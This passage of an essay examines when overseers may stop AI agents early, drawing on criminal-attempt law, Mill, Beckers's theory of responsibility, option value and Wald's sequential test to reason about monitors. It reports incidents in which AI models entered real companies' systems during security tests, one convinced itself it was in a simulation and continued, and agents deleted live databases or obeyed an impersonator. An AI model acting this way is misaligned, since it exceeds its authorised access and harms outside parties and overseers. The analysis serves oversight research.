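Smilansky does not give this response. Lake reports that Smilansky, in a later exchange with the philosopher Stephen Kearns, accepted that there would be no point in waiting to give someone a chance we know for certain he won't take. He argues that this is a problem for compatibilists, who would hold Algy responsible for speeding. If determinism is true and Ben can calculate that Algy will speed, they have no principled reason to delay the fine.

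Lake answers that the difficulty comes from certainty and has little to do with determinism. Suppose nothing determines Algy's choice, but a time traveller tells Ben that Algy is going to speed. People who believe in undetermined free choices now face the same problem as compatibilists. If Ben should wait because Algy might in fact change his mind, the time traveller's report removes that reason. If Ben should wait out of respect for Algy's ability to change his mind, a compatibilist can say that Algy has that ability too.

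Smilansky's argument therefore holds only in part if the prediction is perfect. Waiting can't improve a result that is already certain, but it may still be the right way to treat somebody. Courts give a hearing to a defendant who was filmed committing the crime, and few people would call the hearing pointless because the verdict is easy to predict. This reason for waiting applies only to a person who is owed such treatment regardless of the outcome.

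Lake prefers objections that don't rely on a change of mind. He argues that a punishment should make sense to the person who undergoes it, and that Algy can hardly find it reasonable to be punished for something that is still up to him. Lake also thinks that a fine in advance looks like a licence to offend. Williams rejects this second point because, by the same reasoning, punishment after a crime would entitle the criminal to have committed it. But he agrees that someone who has already been punished in full has little left to fear.

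Williams also points out that if the department punishes Charles today and then unexpectedly manages to prevent the assault, it will have punished someone who is innocent even by New's definition. New's argument covers only offences that actually happen, so an overseer who stops a deletion cannot use it to justify penalising the agent.

### How far a person may go before it is an attempt

Criminal courts face a practical version of the problem. They punish some people for crimes they did not complete, so they must decide when preparation ends and an attempt begins. Lawyers call the time before that point the *locus poenitentiae*, or place for repentance. A person who turns back during that time has not committed an attempt and needs no defence to one, although he may have committed another offence, such as carrying a weapon.

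The last-act test leaves the most room to change one's mind. It goes back to *R v Eagleton*, an English case of 1855 about a baker who cheated the parish by supplying underweight loaves for the poor. The judges upheld his conviction because he had nothing left to do to obtain the money. On a strict version of this test, a would-be arsonist can change his mind until he applies the match.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes preferred to ask whether the person had come dangerously close to success. New York's highest court applied a similar test in *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Four men, two of them armed, drove around the city looking for a man they expected to be carrying a payroll. The police arrested them while they were still searching. The court reversed Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men hadn't found their target and so hadn't come close enough to robbing him.

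The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, treats conduct as a criminal attempt at an earlier point. It requires a substantial step that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose, and its examples include searching for the intended victim. Under this test, a jury could have convicted Rizzo.

An attempt also requires an intention to commit the crime, which may have no counterpart in software. But if we apply only the part of each test that concerns conduct, the migrating agent would pass the three lines at different moments:

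| Test | What the person must have done | When the migrating agent would get there |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial step | something that strongly confirms the purpose | it writes a script that would delete the backup |
| Dangerous proximity | come very near to completing the crime | it has the script ready and access to the backup |
| Last act | everything he believes he needs to do | it runs the script |

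The state may not punish anyone for an attempt until he reaches the line, wherever it is, and before then he can turn back freely. All three tests require more than a thought, so an agent that has only considered deleting the backup would still be well within this period, the "place for repentance".

Legal systems disagree about whether to punish people who begin a crime and then stop. In *Commonwealth v. Peaslee*, a Massachusetts case of 1901, a man had prepared a building for burning and was driving towards it. A quarter of a mile away, he said he had changed his mind and turned back. Holmes found the charge faulty but wrote that a properly drafted one could have led to a conviction. English law has no defence of abandonment. German law does not punish an attempt that the person voluntarily gives up, and the Model Penal Code offers a defence if the change of mind is voluntary and complete.

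Under the Code, a stop isn't voluntary if the person gives up because he has noticed a greater risk of getting caught, and it isn't complete if he is only waiting for a better moment. The stop would not have counted as voluntary in *R v Taylor*, an English case of 1859, in which a man struck a match beside a haystack and blew it out when he saw that somebody was watching him.

The Code's drafters gave two reasons for the defence. A person who turns back voluntarily has shown that he is less dangerous than his earlier conduct suggested, and the prospect of escaping punishment gives others an incentive to turn back too. Unlike Smilansky's argument, neither reason depends on respect for persons.

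### Mill's bridge and his poisons

John Stuart Mill discusses prevention in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and the man is an adult in a fit state to think, Mill thinks the onlooker should only warn him and let him decide.

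Mill allows more interference when the danger is to other people. Someone who sees a person evidently preparing to commit a crime may intervene before he commits it. But Mill warns that governments can abuse the power to prevent crimes far more easily than the power to punish them, because almost any legitimate activity can fairly be represented as making some offence easier. For example, he says a ban on poison would be right if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would affect those buyers too. He would rather have sellers label it and record who bought it and why.

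Many early signs of a deviation also appear in ordinary work, just as people buy poison for ordinary reasons. Most of the sessions that Snowflake's detector flagged were ordinary work of this kind. If an overseer is allowed to end a run because of anything that makes a deviation more likely, she can end almost any run.

The people who rely on the agent would suffer from this power. When a provider ends the migration without good reason, the company loses a night's work and some control over its own affairs. Mill's warning therefore applies to the oversight of AI agents even if the agents have no liberty to lose.

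### Stopping without punishing

These arguments about punishment apply only partly to an overseer, because stopping a run is not punishment. *Legal Reparations* (2014) quotes the philosopher Stanley Benn, who held that we inflict punishment deliberately because of an offence, and that its unpleasantness is essential to it. The pain of a dentist's drill, by contrast, is only a side effect of the treatment. A monitor that ends the migration at t1 is not responding to an offence, and ending it would serve the same purpose just as well if the agent lost nothing.

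The law lets the police interrupt a crime well before a court could convict anyone of attempting it, and the less an intervention burdens the person, the less evidence the police need. The judges who reversed Rizzo's conviction praised the police for their excellent work in preventing a serious crime. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective had watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about two dozen times in total. The US Supreme Court accepted that he could stop them briefly and search them for weapons, although he could not have proved that they were planning a robbery.

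The legal tests for attempt are therefore a poor guide to when an overseer may stop a run. An overseer who had to wait for the last act would have had no time to intervene in the PocketOS case, where a single call deleted the database. The law does support a narrower rule, that stopping an agent on an early sign should not count as finding it guilty.

Prevention can still burden people who have done nothing wrong. Williams writes that someone who believes punishment is justified because offenders deserve it may accept preventive detention, since it is not punishment. But the detainee is innocent of the predicted crime, so the authorities owe him compensation, or should at least inconvenience him as little as possible. They should release him once the predicted time of the crime has passed, because he can no longer commit it. If an overseer's suspicion about the migration proves groundless,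 the company is similarly entitled to have its run resumed quickly.

### Could the agent itself have a claim?

In Lake's account of Smilansky, waiting respects Algy's capacity to improve his moral character and do his duty. This capacity requires more than having interests. A mouse has an interest in not suffering, but nobody owes it a chance to improve morally before removing it from a larder. Likewise, an AI system might deserve decent treatment without having any claim to a last chance to correct itself.

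Researchers disagree about whether present AI systems have interests. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms, which makes it unlikely in current software. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and they urge developers to prepare. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some agents built on language models already have beliefs and desires, and that this could give them wellbeing even without consciousness. The philosopher David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), focuses instead on the relationships people form with a machine.

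Even if an AI system has standing, it isn't obvious who loses a chance when an overseer ends one run. Algy faces his choice only once, tomorrow morning, but the same model may be at work in thousands of other runs at the same time and may face a similar choice in many of them. To apply Smilansky's argument to the migration, one has to say whether the person is the run, the model, or something else, and then show that it can improve morally. No one has yet shown this for present systems, so respect for the agent is at most a weak reason to wait.

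### What the chance is worth without a claim

There are still practical reasons to leave an agent the chance to correct itself. One is that it may then finish the work. Another is that turning back is evidence about whoever does it, which is the first of the Code's two reasons for the defence of abandonment. If an agent considers deleting the backup, rejects the idea and writes to the operator, the company learns something about how the agent handles a shortage of disk space. The company would learn only that deletion came up if the overseer ended the run at the first mention of it.

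The Code's conditions are also useful for judging whether an agent has corrected itself. An agent that stops because it has found signs of a monitor is like the man with the match at the haystack, and it may not stop in runs where it believes nobody is watching. An agent that holds off now and deletes the backup an hour later hasn't corrected itself. An overseer who wants to count self-corrections as evidence therefore needs to know why each agent stopped and what it did next.

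### Models that stopped by themselves, and some that didn't

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test, which required Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment had an unintended internet connection. Google confirmed the incidents in September.

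According to Sabin, the model stopped as soon as it realised that the companies were real. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying, "In all three of these instances, the model stopped." She adds that the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test. She does not explain what made it stop, and Google has an interest in giving a reassuring account.

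If the account is right, Gemini did correct itself, but it recognised its mistake only after it had entered a real company's systems. Its instructions covered a fictional company, so the deviation began as soon as it entered. Stopping may have limited the damage but could not undo the intrusion.

The model was not supposed to be able to get online, so its first contact with the internet was an early sign that something was wrong. A monitor that ended the run at that point would have prevented all three intrusions. Little useful work would have been lost, since the model was pursuing the wrong target, but Google would not have found out that Gemini stops in such a situation. Google and its testing partner learned this from a run that put three outside companies at risk.

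Three stops out of three are also weak evidence. If a model carries on with probability q each time, and the cases are independent, the chance that it stops three times in a row is

(1 − q)³.

A model that carries on 63% of the time would still stop three times in a row about 5% of the time. So by the usual statistical standard, three stops in a row don't rule out a model that carries on more than 60% of the time. Google would need 59 stops in a row to rule out a model that carries on more than 5% of the time.

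Anthropic had already found a more mixed record in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The environments were again Irregular's, and the instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Three models were involved:

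- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system it had entered was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and never returned to the question. Its code went on to run on 15 real systems.
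- An internal research model concluded, late in its run, that its target was real, and stopped.

Only one of the six runs ended in self-correction, and Anthropic writes that even this model went further before stopping than the company would have wanted. The Opus 4.7 runs also show that a model can recognise a mistake and still continue. The model that stopped was the newest of the three. Anthropic thinks this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

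These cases cannot show how often models correct themselves, because the reviewers were looking for intrusions. A model that noticed the open connection and stopped before entering anything would not have produced an incident to report. The searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the company's first review had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

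Most of these models had time to correct themselves but were working from false information. Mythos 5 considered the right question but reached the wrong answer in a test where it had been told it was offline. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. In the migration, the company could likewise tell the agent at the start that the backup is the only copy and that the agent must ask before touching it.

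## Who is responsible when a system is stopped before it has done anything?

If a monitor ends the migration as soon as the agent mentions deleting the backup, the company is left with an intact backup and an unfinished job. The agent has deleted nothing, so the only act with consequences so far is the stop. Whether the agent or the overseer is responsible for anything depends on what responsibility requires.

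### A definition written for software

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines responsibility in a way that an engineer could apply to a program. The definition covers responsibility for outcomes, as distinct from blame and praise. People are to blame for an outcome only if they are responsible for it, but they are also responsible for outcomes that are harmless or good. An agent that performs action a is responsible for outcome o if it meets two conditions.

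The causal condition requires that the action caused the outcome. Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of facts that together guarantee the outcome and would not guarantee it without the action. If the action leads to the outcome through intermediate events, each step must meet this test. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome through the same chain of events.

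The epistemic condition concerns what the agent believed before it acted. There must be an alternative action a′ for which

P(o | do a) > P(o | do a′),

or, if those two probabilities are equal,

P(a causes o) > P(a′ causes o).

For Beckers, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it believed it could have made the outcome less likely or, failing that, could have made itself less likely to be a cause. The second condition is needed for cases such as a ten-man firing squad, where each soldier believes the prisoner will die whatever that soldier does. Without it, nobody would be responsible for the death.

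Beckers applies the definition to a version of Frankfurt's case in which Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not done so, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Three equations describe the situation:

- death = poisoning or shooting
- shooting = manipulation
- manipulation = no poisoning

The poisoning guarantees Smith's death, and without it Black's manipulation would have led to his death instead. The poisoning is therefore the cause, and Black's manipulation is a backup that never operates. This is early preemption. In late preemption, the backup is already under way. For example, a second assassin has fired, but the first bullet kills the victim before the second can hit him.

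Jones also believes that Smith's death depends on the poison, so he meets both conditions. He only needs to believe that he has an alternative, even if he doesn't have one. He would be responsible even if he knew about Black, because he could still have avoided causing the death himself. Frankfurt was writing about responsibility for an action and Beckers writes about responsibility for its consequence, but Beckers thinks the same analysis covers both.

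Philosophers usually add a third condition for responsibility, that the agent controlled its action. Beckers assumes this condition is met whenever the program runs correctly. He also assumes that the agent has a set of possible actions and assigns probabilities to different accounts of what causes what. A language model doesn't come with a list of these probabilities. An engineer could ask it for predictions, but they may not match whatever guides its behaviour.

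Another difficulty is that the formal condition depends on what the agent believed, not what it should have believed. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and its code then ran on real systems. If it was certain of the simulation, it saw no action as more likely than another to harm a real system, so it is not responsible under the definition, although we would be less willing to excuse a person who talked himself out of an obvious worry.

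### What can be attributed to the agent

An agent stopped at the early sign has caused no loss, so it is not responsible for one. If it only mentioned the backup, it may just have been making a sensible check of what is filling the disk. A written plan to delete the backup is at least a fact about that run, but it has not caused anything. Beckers uses an example from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl in which A loads B's gun, B never fires, and C shoots the prisoner. A is not responsible for the death, even if he loaded the gun only because he was convinced that B would use it. An agent that has written a deletion script but not run it is in the same position as A.

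In the invented replays, 10 of 100 continuations from before the disk shortage ended in deletion. That figure describes the model's disposition in that situation, and it applies equally to the 70 runs in which the backup never came up, because all 100 began from the same saved state. It gives the company a reason to change the instructions or the permissions, but it isn't evidence against the particular run that the monitor happened to stop.

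At onset, the agent has already issued a command it had no permission to issue, and it is responsible for that even if the monitor blocks the command. Issuing the command is the outward part of an attempt, without the intention that criminal law also requires. It resembles the act of the second assassin, who is not responsible for the death, although Beckers considers his act blameworthy.

A run that finishes well without the monitor intervening has the same structure as the case of Jones and the poison, except that the outcome is good. The agent's conduct causes the backup to survive, and the monitor, which could have saved it, never acts. The monitor's readiness to step in doesn't reduce the agent's part in that result. The monitor could have saved the records but not moved them, so no other cause stood ready to complete the migration. It is again doubtful whether the agent meets the epistemic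 condition, because if deletion never came up, it is hard to say what the agent believed about it.

### The overseer as a cause

An overseer who ends all 30 runs that show the sign is responsible for 30 unfinished migrations. On Beckers's definition, she is also responsible for the backup surviving in all 30, including the 20 in which the agent would have left it alone. An outcome can have two causes that would each have been enough to produce it. In his first example, two snipers' bullets reach a victim's heart at the same moment, and each sniper is responsible for the death even though neither could have prevented it.

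The definition therefore treats a false stop and a justified one alike. The difference is whether the stop led to a better result than the one it prevented, and Beckers leaves that comparison to a theory of blame and praise. An overseer is not to blame for every false stop, any more than a doctor is for every biopsy that comes back negative. She is to blame if the sign was too weak to justify the stop, or if she ended the run when holding one command would have been enough.

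A late stop is a different failure. Suppose she sees the sign, lets the run continue, and steps in only after the backup has gone. The agent's command caused the loss, but so did her waiting, because the deletion needed both. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility:

d = [P(o | do a) − P(o | do a″)] + α × [P(a causes o) − P(a″ causes o)],

where a″ is the alternative that the agent believed safest and α sets the weight of the second difference, which he ignores when it is negative. For an overseer who knows the replay figures, the safest alternative is to stop the run. With α at zero, her degree of responsibility for the loss is 10/30, or 0.33, if she waited at a mention of the backup. If she waited when the agent had already written a plan, it is 10/12, or 0.83.

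People have an excuse for failing to stop a system if they had too little time to act. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a person who was nominally watching could hardly have prevented it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) calls someone in that position a "liability sponge", a term Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang introduced in work on automated aviation for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine without having control of it. The people who gave the agent access to the live database had far more control over the outcome than anyone watching it could have had.

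Overseers who prefer never to intervene, so that nothing that happens is their doing, may still be responsible for the outcome. Beckers gives an example in which a man thinks it 60% likely that someone else will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. He turns on a second switch, which makes the explosion certain but, because of the wiring, lowers the chance that his own choice causes it from 60% to 40%. The other person leaves their switch off, and the bomb explodes. Beckers holds the first man responsible because he knowingly made the explosion more likely, and doesn't accept as a defence that he reduced his own part in it.

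### A button that would have failed

Now suppose the overseer sees the delete command coming, could press a stop button, and doesn't bother. She doesn't know that somebody disconnected the button last week.

She is in the same position as John on the beach in the unseen sharks case, which Fischer and Mark Ravizza introduced in 1998. Like him, she is responsible for not trying, but not for failing.

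The answer therefore depends on who is asking. An employer deciding whether to keep this overseer should treat her the same as a colleague who ignored a working button, since both were equally careless, but a customer seeking compensation for the lost records would have a much better case against the colleague than against her.

Carolina Sartorio's railway example, which Fischer discusses, extends the point from omissions to acts. A man wants someone on the line to die. He believes the main track is broken, so he flips a switch to send the train along a side track that rejoins the main one before it reaches the victim. The train kills the victim. If the main track was broken, the man is responsible for the death. If someone had repaired it without his knowledge, the train would have reached the victim either way, and Sartorio thinks the man is responsible for acting with a bad intention but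 not for the death.

Beckers's definition gives a different answer. If the causal model has a variable for each track, the man caused the death by sending the train along the side track, just as Jones caused Smith's death by poison. For the disconnected button, the answer depends on whether the model treats the button's state as a variable. If it does, the command and her failure to press together guarantee the loss whether or not the button works, so her omission is a cause. If the disconnection is part of the fixed background, the command alone guarantees the loss and her omission adds nothing. The definition cannot settle the case because its answer changes with this choice, and the judgement about the sharks seems more secure than either model.

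In practice, if the stop button doesn't work, whoever should have tested it may also be responsible. An overseer who knows it doesn't work has no reason to press it, but she may still be to blame for not calling the provider.

Perez describes a real case in which the stop button worked. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though some tried to help in other ways. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. If an early press would have saved him, the riders who saw both the man and the button cannot be excused on the ground that they were unable to save him. Those who never noticed the button have a better excuse, because they did not know they could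 stop the escalator.

### How often somebody could have stopped it

To find out how often harmful AI systems have a stop within someone's reach, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He coded 1,400 incidents and set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows:

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---:|
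| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available and nobody used it | 340 |
| No stop in place: the technology existed, but no one had authority to require its use | 506 |
| No stop in place: the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80%. A withdrawal after the harm was complete doesn't count as a stop. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez still classes the incident as one without a stop.

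The 340 incidents most closely resemble the escalator case, while the 632 without a stop in place look more like an escalator with no stop button installed. Moral responsibility doesn't follow this division exactly, though. An operator may be able to switch off its own system even if no law requires it to, and Perez acknowledges that a coder could reasonably classify that stop as either available or absent. The operator's power to act matters more for blame than the lack of a legal duty, so some of the 506 incidents probably also involved somebody who could have stopped the system.

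Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents first, each without access to the other's answers. Their answers matched in 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. The second figure corresponds to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules fixed in advance. Where no other rule applied, he counted a doubtful stop as available and unused, so the count of 340 may be too high. He also checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

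The database contains only incidents that somebody reported. A stop that prevented all harm would rarely be included, so we can't use the study to estimate how many early stops were mistaken. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles and robots. The study is therefore good evidence that harmful systems often keep running unchecked, but weak evidence about software agents like the one in the migration.

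### When nobody seems responsible

If nobody could have stopped a system and nobody foresaw what it would do, perhaps nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarizes his argument. We normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but an autonomous machine may do things its manufacturer could not have foreseen. Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

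Responsibility can be hard to assign, as in a case from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026). As Perez recounts it, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility in such systems should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent, and they leave the question open.

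The main reply is that the responsibility gap appears only if we first assign the machine some responsibility. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage. A system that cannot bear responsibility takes none away from the people around it, so designers are responsible for how they built it, deployers for where they put it, and operators for checking its work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) draws a similar rule from the law of principals and agents: whoever delegates a task stays responsible for what the delegate foreseeably does.

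This reply is strong where people can foresee the kind of conduct, even if they can't foresee the instance. Nobody could have known that this agent would target the backup tonight, but after the Replit and PocketOS cases, anyone who gives an agent the power to delete a live database can see the danger. The reply is weaker where nobody had imagined the conduct or there is no identifiable owner. For those cases, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable.

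The same reply applies to an automated monitor. Whoever sets its trigger can't predict which harmless run it will end next, but can find out roughly how many it will end. The person who chose to end every run that mentions the backup also chose the 20 false stops in the replays, and can't blame the monitor for them.

### Answering for what did not happen

An overseer who blocks a delete command can show the command as evidence in her defense, but one who acts on an early sign can defend herself only by saying what would have happened if she hadn't prevented it.

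Stops ordered by governments raise the same difficulty. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It fully restored access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method. The stop covered two whole models rather than a single run, but outsiders still cannot tell whether it prevented anything.

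Some records would let others test an overseer's claim about the migration:

- The rule she acted on, written down before the run, and the exact text that triggered it. These show whether she followed her own policy, though not whether the policy was any good.
- The saved state at the moment of the stop, with the agent's tools and permissions. Restarting from that state would test her claim about the risk. If none of 100 continuations deletes the backup, the chance of deletion was probably below 3%.
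- The later conduct of other flagged runs that she allowed to continue in isolation, which shows how far to trust the sign in general.
- What she knew at the time and which milder measures she had available. Blame depends on these, even if later replays show that she was wrong about the risk.

Such records can support a claim about probability much more easily than a claim about what the stopped run would have done, which would require an exact replay. An overseer does better to claim that runs in this state delete the backup about a third of the time, because other people can test that claim and show whether it is wrong.

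The records also have to survive. Perez points out that an agent may alter any record it can reach and that cutting the power can corrupt the logs. Someone other than the overseer must be able to read the records too, because she has an interest in showing that her stop was necessary. Perez proposes that every emergency order to halt an AI system state its reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority justifies it again, and that those affected be able to get a prompt review. A provider that ends a customer's migration on suspicion could do the same by telling the customer what the monitor detected and running the replays before morning.

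## How long can an overseer wait before waiting removes options of its own?

When the migrating agent starts reasoning about deleting the backup, the overseer can still block a delete command, copy the backup to another machine or wake the operator. Once the backup is gone, she can only look for another copy and warn the people who will need it. Stopping the run at t1 removes options from the agent, but waiting too long removes them from the overseer and from people who had no say in the decision, such as the customers who came to collect rental cars after the PocketOS deletion.

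### The value of not deciding yet

Economists worked out in the 1970s what a person can lose by deciding too soon. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Because nobody can undo the development, waiting keeps both choices open while people may learn what the land is worth. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

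Suppose a planner could flood a valley for a dam worth 60. The untouched valley is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and a survey will settle which by next year. If she had to decide for good today, she would compare 60 with an average of 50 and build. If she waits for the survey, she keeps the valley when it is worth 100 and builds when it is worth nothing:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.

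Leaving the valley alone for a year is therefore worth 20 more than building now, entirely because the planner can act on the survey. Arrow and Fisher called this extra amount quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the planner only compares averages. But waiting forgoes a year of the dam's electricity, and if that is worth more than 20, she should build at once.

In the valley, only building is irreversible, but both of an overseer's choices may be. A deleted backup may be impossible to recover, and so may a discarded migration, for instance if the company's lease on the old server ends at midnight. Climate policy poses the same difficulty. Charles Kolstad pointed out in the 1990s that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the science is settled. But money spent on equipment to cut them can't be recovered either,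 which is a reason to wait. A planner or an overseer can't follow the advice to keep her options open until she has compared the two losses.

### When waiting is better than stopping

Suppose the overseer has seen an early sign. She can end the run now, or let it continue and stop it only if the deviation begins. Four quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the run will deviate;
- L, the harm if the deviation succeeds;
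- B, the benefit of a finished run;
- r, the chance that a stop at onset still prevents the harm.

Ending the run now brings no benefit and no harm, so its value is 0. If she waits, the run finishes with probability 1 − p and is worth B. Otherwise it deviates, and she tries to stop it. If the late stop works, she again gets 0, and if it fails she loses L. So

value of waiting = (1 − p)B − p(1 − r)L,

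and waiting is better when

p(1 − r)L < (1 − p)B.

In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, a flagged run had about a 15% chance of deviating. If B is 1, L measures harm in units of one finished run. If a late stop works 95% of the time, waiting is better when L is below 0.85 / (0.15 × 0.05), or about 113. If a late stop works only half the time, the limit falls to about 11.

The next table gives the limit for other signs, using the same invented figures as before.

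| What the overseer has seen | p | Limit on L if r = 0.95 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| no sign, where one run in 100 deviates | 0.01 | 1,980 | 198 | 99 |
| the early sign in the 10,000 runs | 0.15 | 113 | 11 | 5.7 |
| the agent mentions deleting the backup | 0.33 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| the agent writes a plan to delete it | 0.83 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the migration, a good result was valued at 8 and the loss of the backup at −1,000, so L is 125 times B. An overseer who sees the agent mention deletion should then end the run, even if a late stop would work 95% of the time. Waiting is better only if r, the chance that a late stop works, is above 98.4%. A rate that high is plausible if something reliably holds every delete command for approval, but not if a person has to notice the command and react.

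The same formula gives the quasi-option value of waiting. With p = 0.15 and L = 20, letting the run continue would be worth 0.85 − 3 = −2.15 if nobody could stop it later, so the overseer should end it. If a late stop works 95% of the time, continuing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, all of which comes from the chance to stop later. If it works only half the time, continuing is worth 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, and the overseer should stop the run at the sign, even though the agent and the sign are the same as before.

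The value of r depends on the agent's surroundings as much as on the overseer. When Railway began applying its 48-hour window to deletions made through its API, it raised r for every customer whose agent might delete something.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on several assumptions, and an overseer should check which of them hold:

- *A stop at the sign always works, and costs exactly one unfinished run.* If she can pause the run and resume it later, a false stop costs less than B, and she should stop more readily.
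- *A late stop prevents either all of the harm or none of it.* If the agent is sending private records to strangers, a stop halfway through saves only the second half.
- *A late stop never hits a harmless run.* The onset monitor in the earlier example wrongly stopped 0.5% of harmless runs, which would lower the limits by only 0.5%.
- *An unstopped deviation brings no benefit beyond what L already takes into account.*
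- *The overseer can afford to go by averages.* With p = 0.15 and r = 0.95, about one flagged run in 133 ends in the full loss. A provider with thousands of customers can treat that as a running cost, but a small company with one database may not survive it.

She also has to estimate p and r. The earlier test of 59 flagged runs estimated p at 15%, with a standard error of about 5 points. With r = 0.95, the limit is 113 if p is 15%, 180 if it is 10%, and 80 if it is 20%. Errors in r matter more. With p at 15%, the limit is 567 if a late stop works 99% of the time and 57 if it works 90% of the time. Overseers may know r less well than p, because few of them have practised a late stop often enough to measure how often it fails.

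The harm and the benefit of waiting often go to different people. Suppose a failed stop would cost the company 50 and its customers 100. The overseer waits if she counts only the company's loss, which is below the limit of 113, but stops the system if she counts the total of 150. A company that doesn't pay for its customers' losses will therefore tend to wait too long.

An alarm raises r only if it leaves somebody enough time to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). That October, OpenAI described its newer monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted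 environments* reports that in a replay this monitoring raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the outside breach, but Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent check.

### Letting the evidence add up

An overseer can also keep watching after the first sign and act once she has enough evidence. Abraham Wald developed the basic method during the Second World War, so that inspectors could accept or reject a batch of military supplies without testing more items than necessary. A monitor could apply his test to a run as follows:

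1. The overseer chooses how often the monitor may raise a false alarm on an ordinary run (α) and how often it may clear a run that will deviate (β).
2. The monitor starts with a score of 1.
3. After each step, it multiplies the score by the probability of what it has just seen in a deviating run, divided by the probability of seeing the same thing in an ordinary run.
4. It raises the alarm if the score reaches (1 − β)/α, clears the run if the score falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise goes on watching.

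Suppose a worrying remark appears in 30% of the steps of a deviating run and 10% of the steps of an ordinary one. Each worrying step multiplies the score by 3, and each clean step multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 90 and clears the run when it falls to about 0.1. It takes five worrying steps in a row to raise the alarm or ten clean ones in a row to clear the run, and longer if the steps are mixed.

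By Wald's approximation, the monitor needs about 25 steps on average to decide about a run that will deviate. It needs only about 11 if the overseer accepts false alarms on 10% of ordinary runs instead of 1%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average. Therefore only a more informative sign, not better statistics, can remove the trade-off between delay and false alarms.

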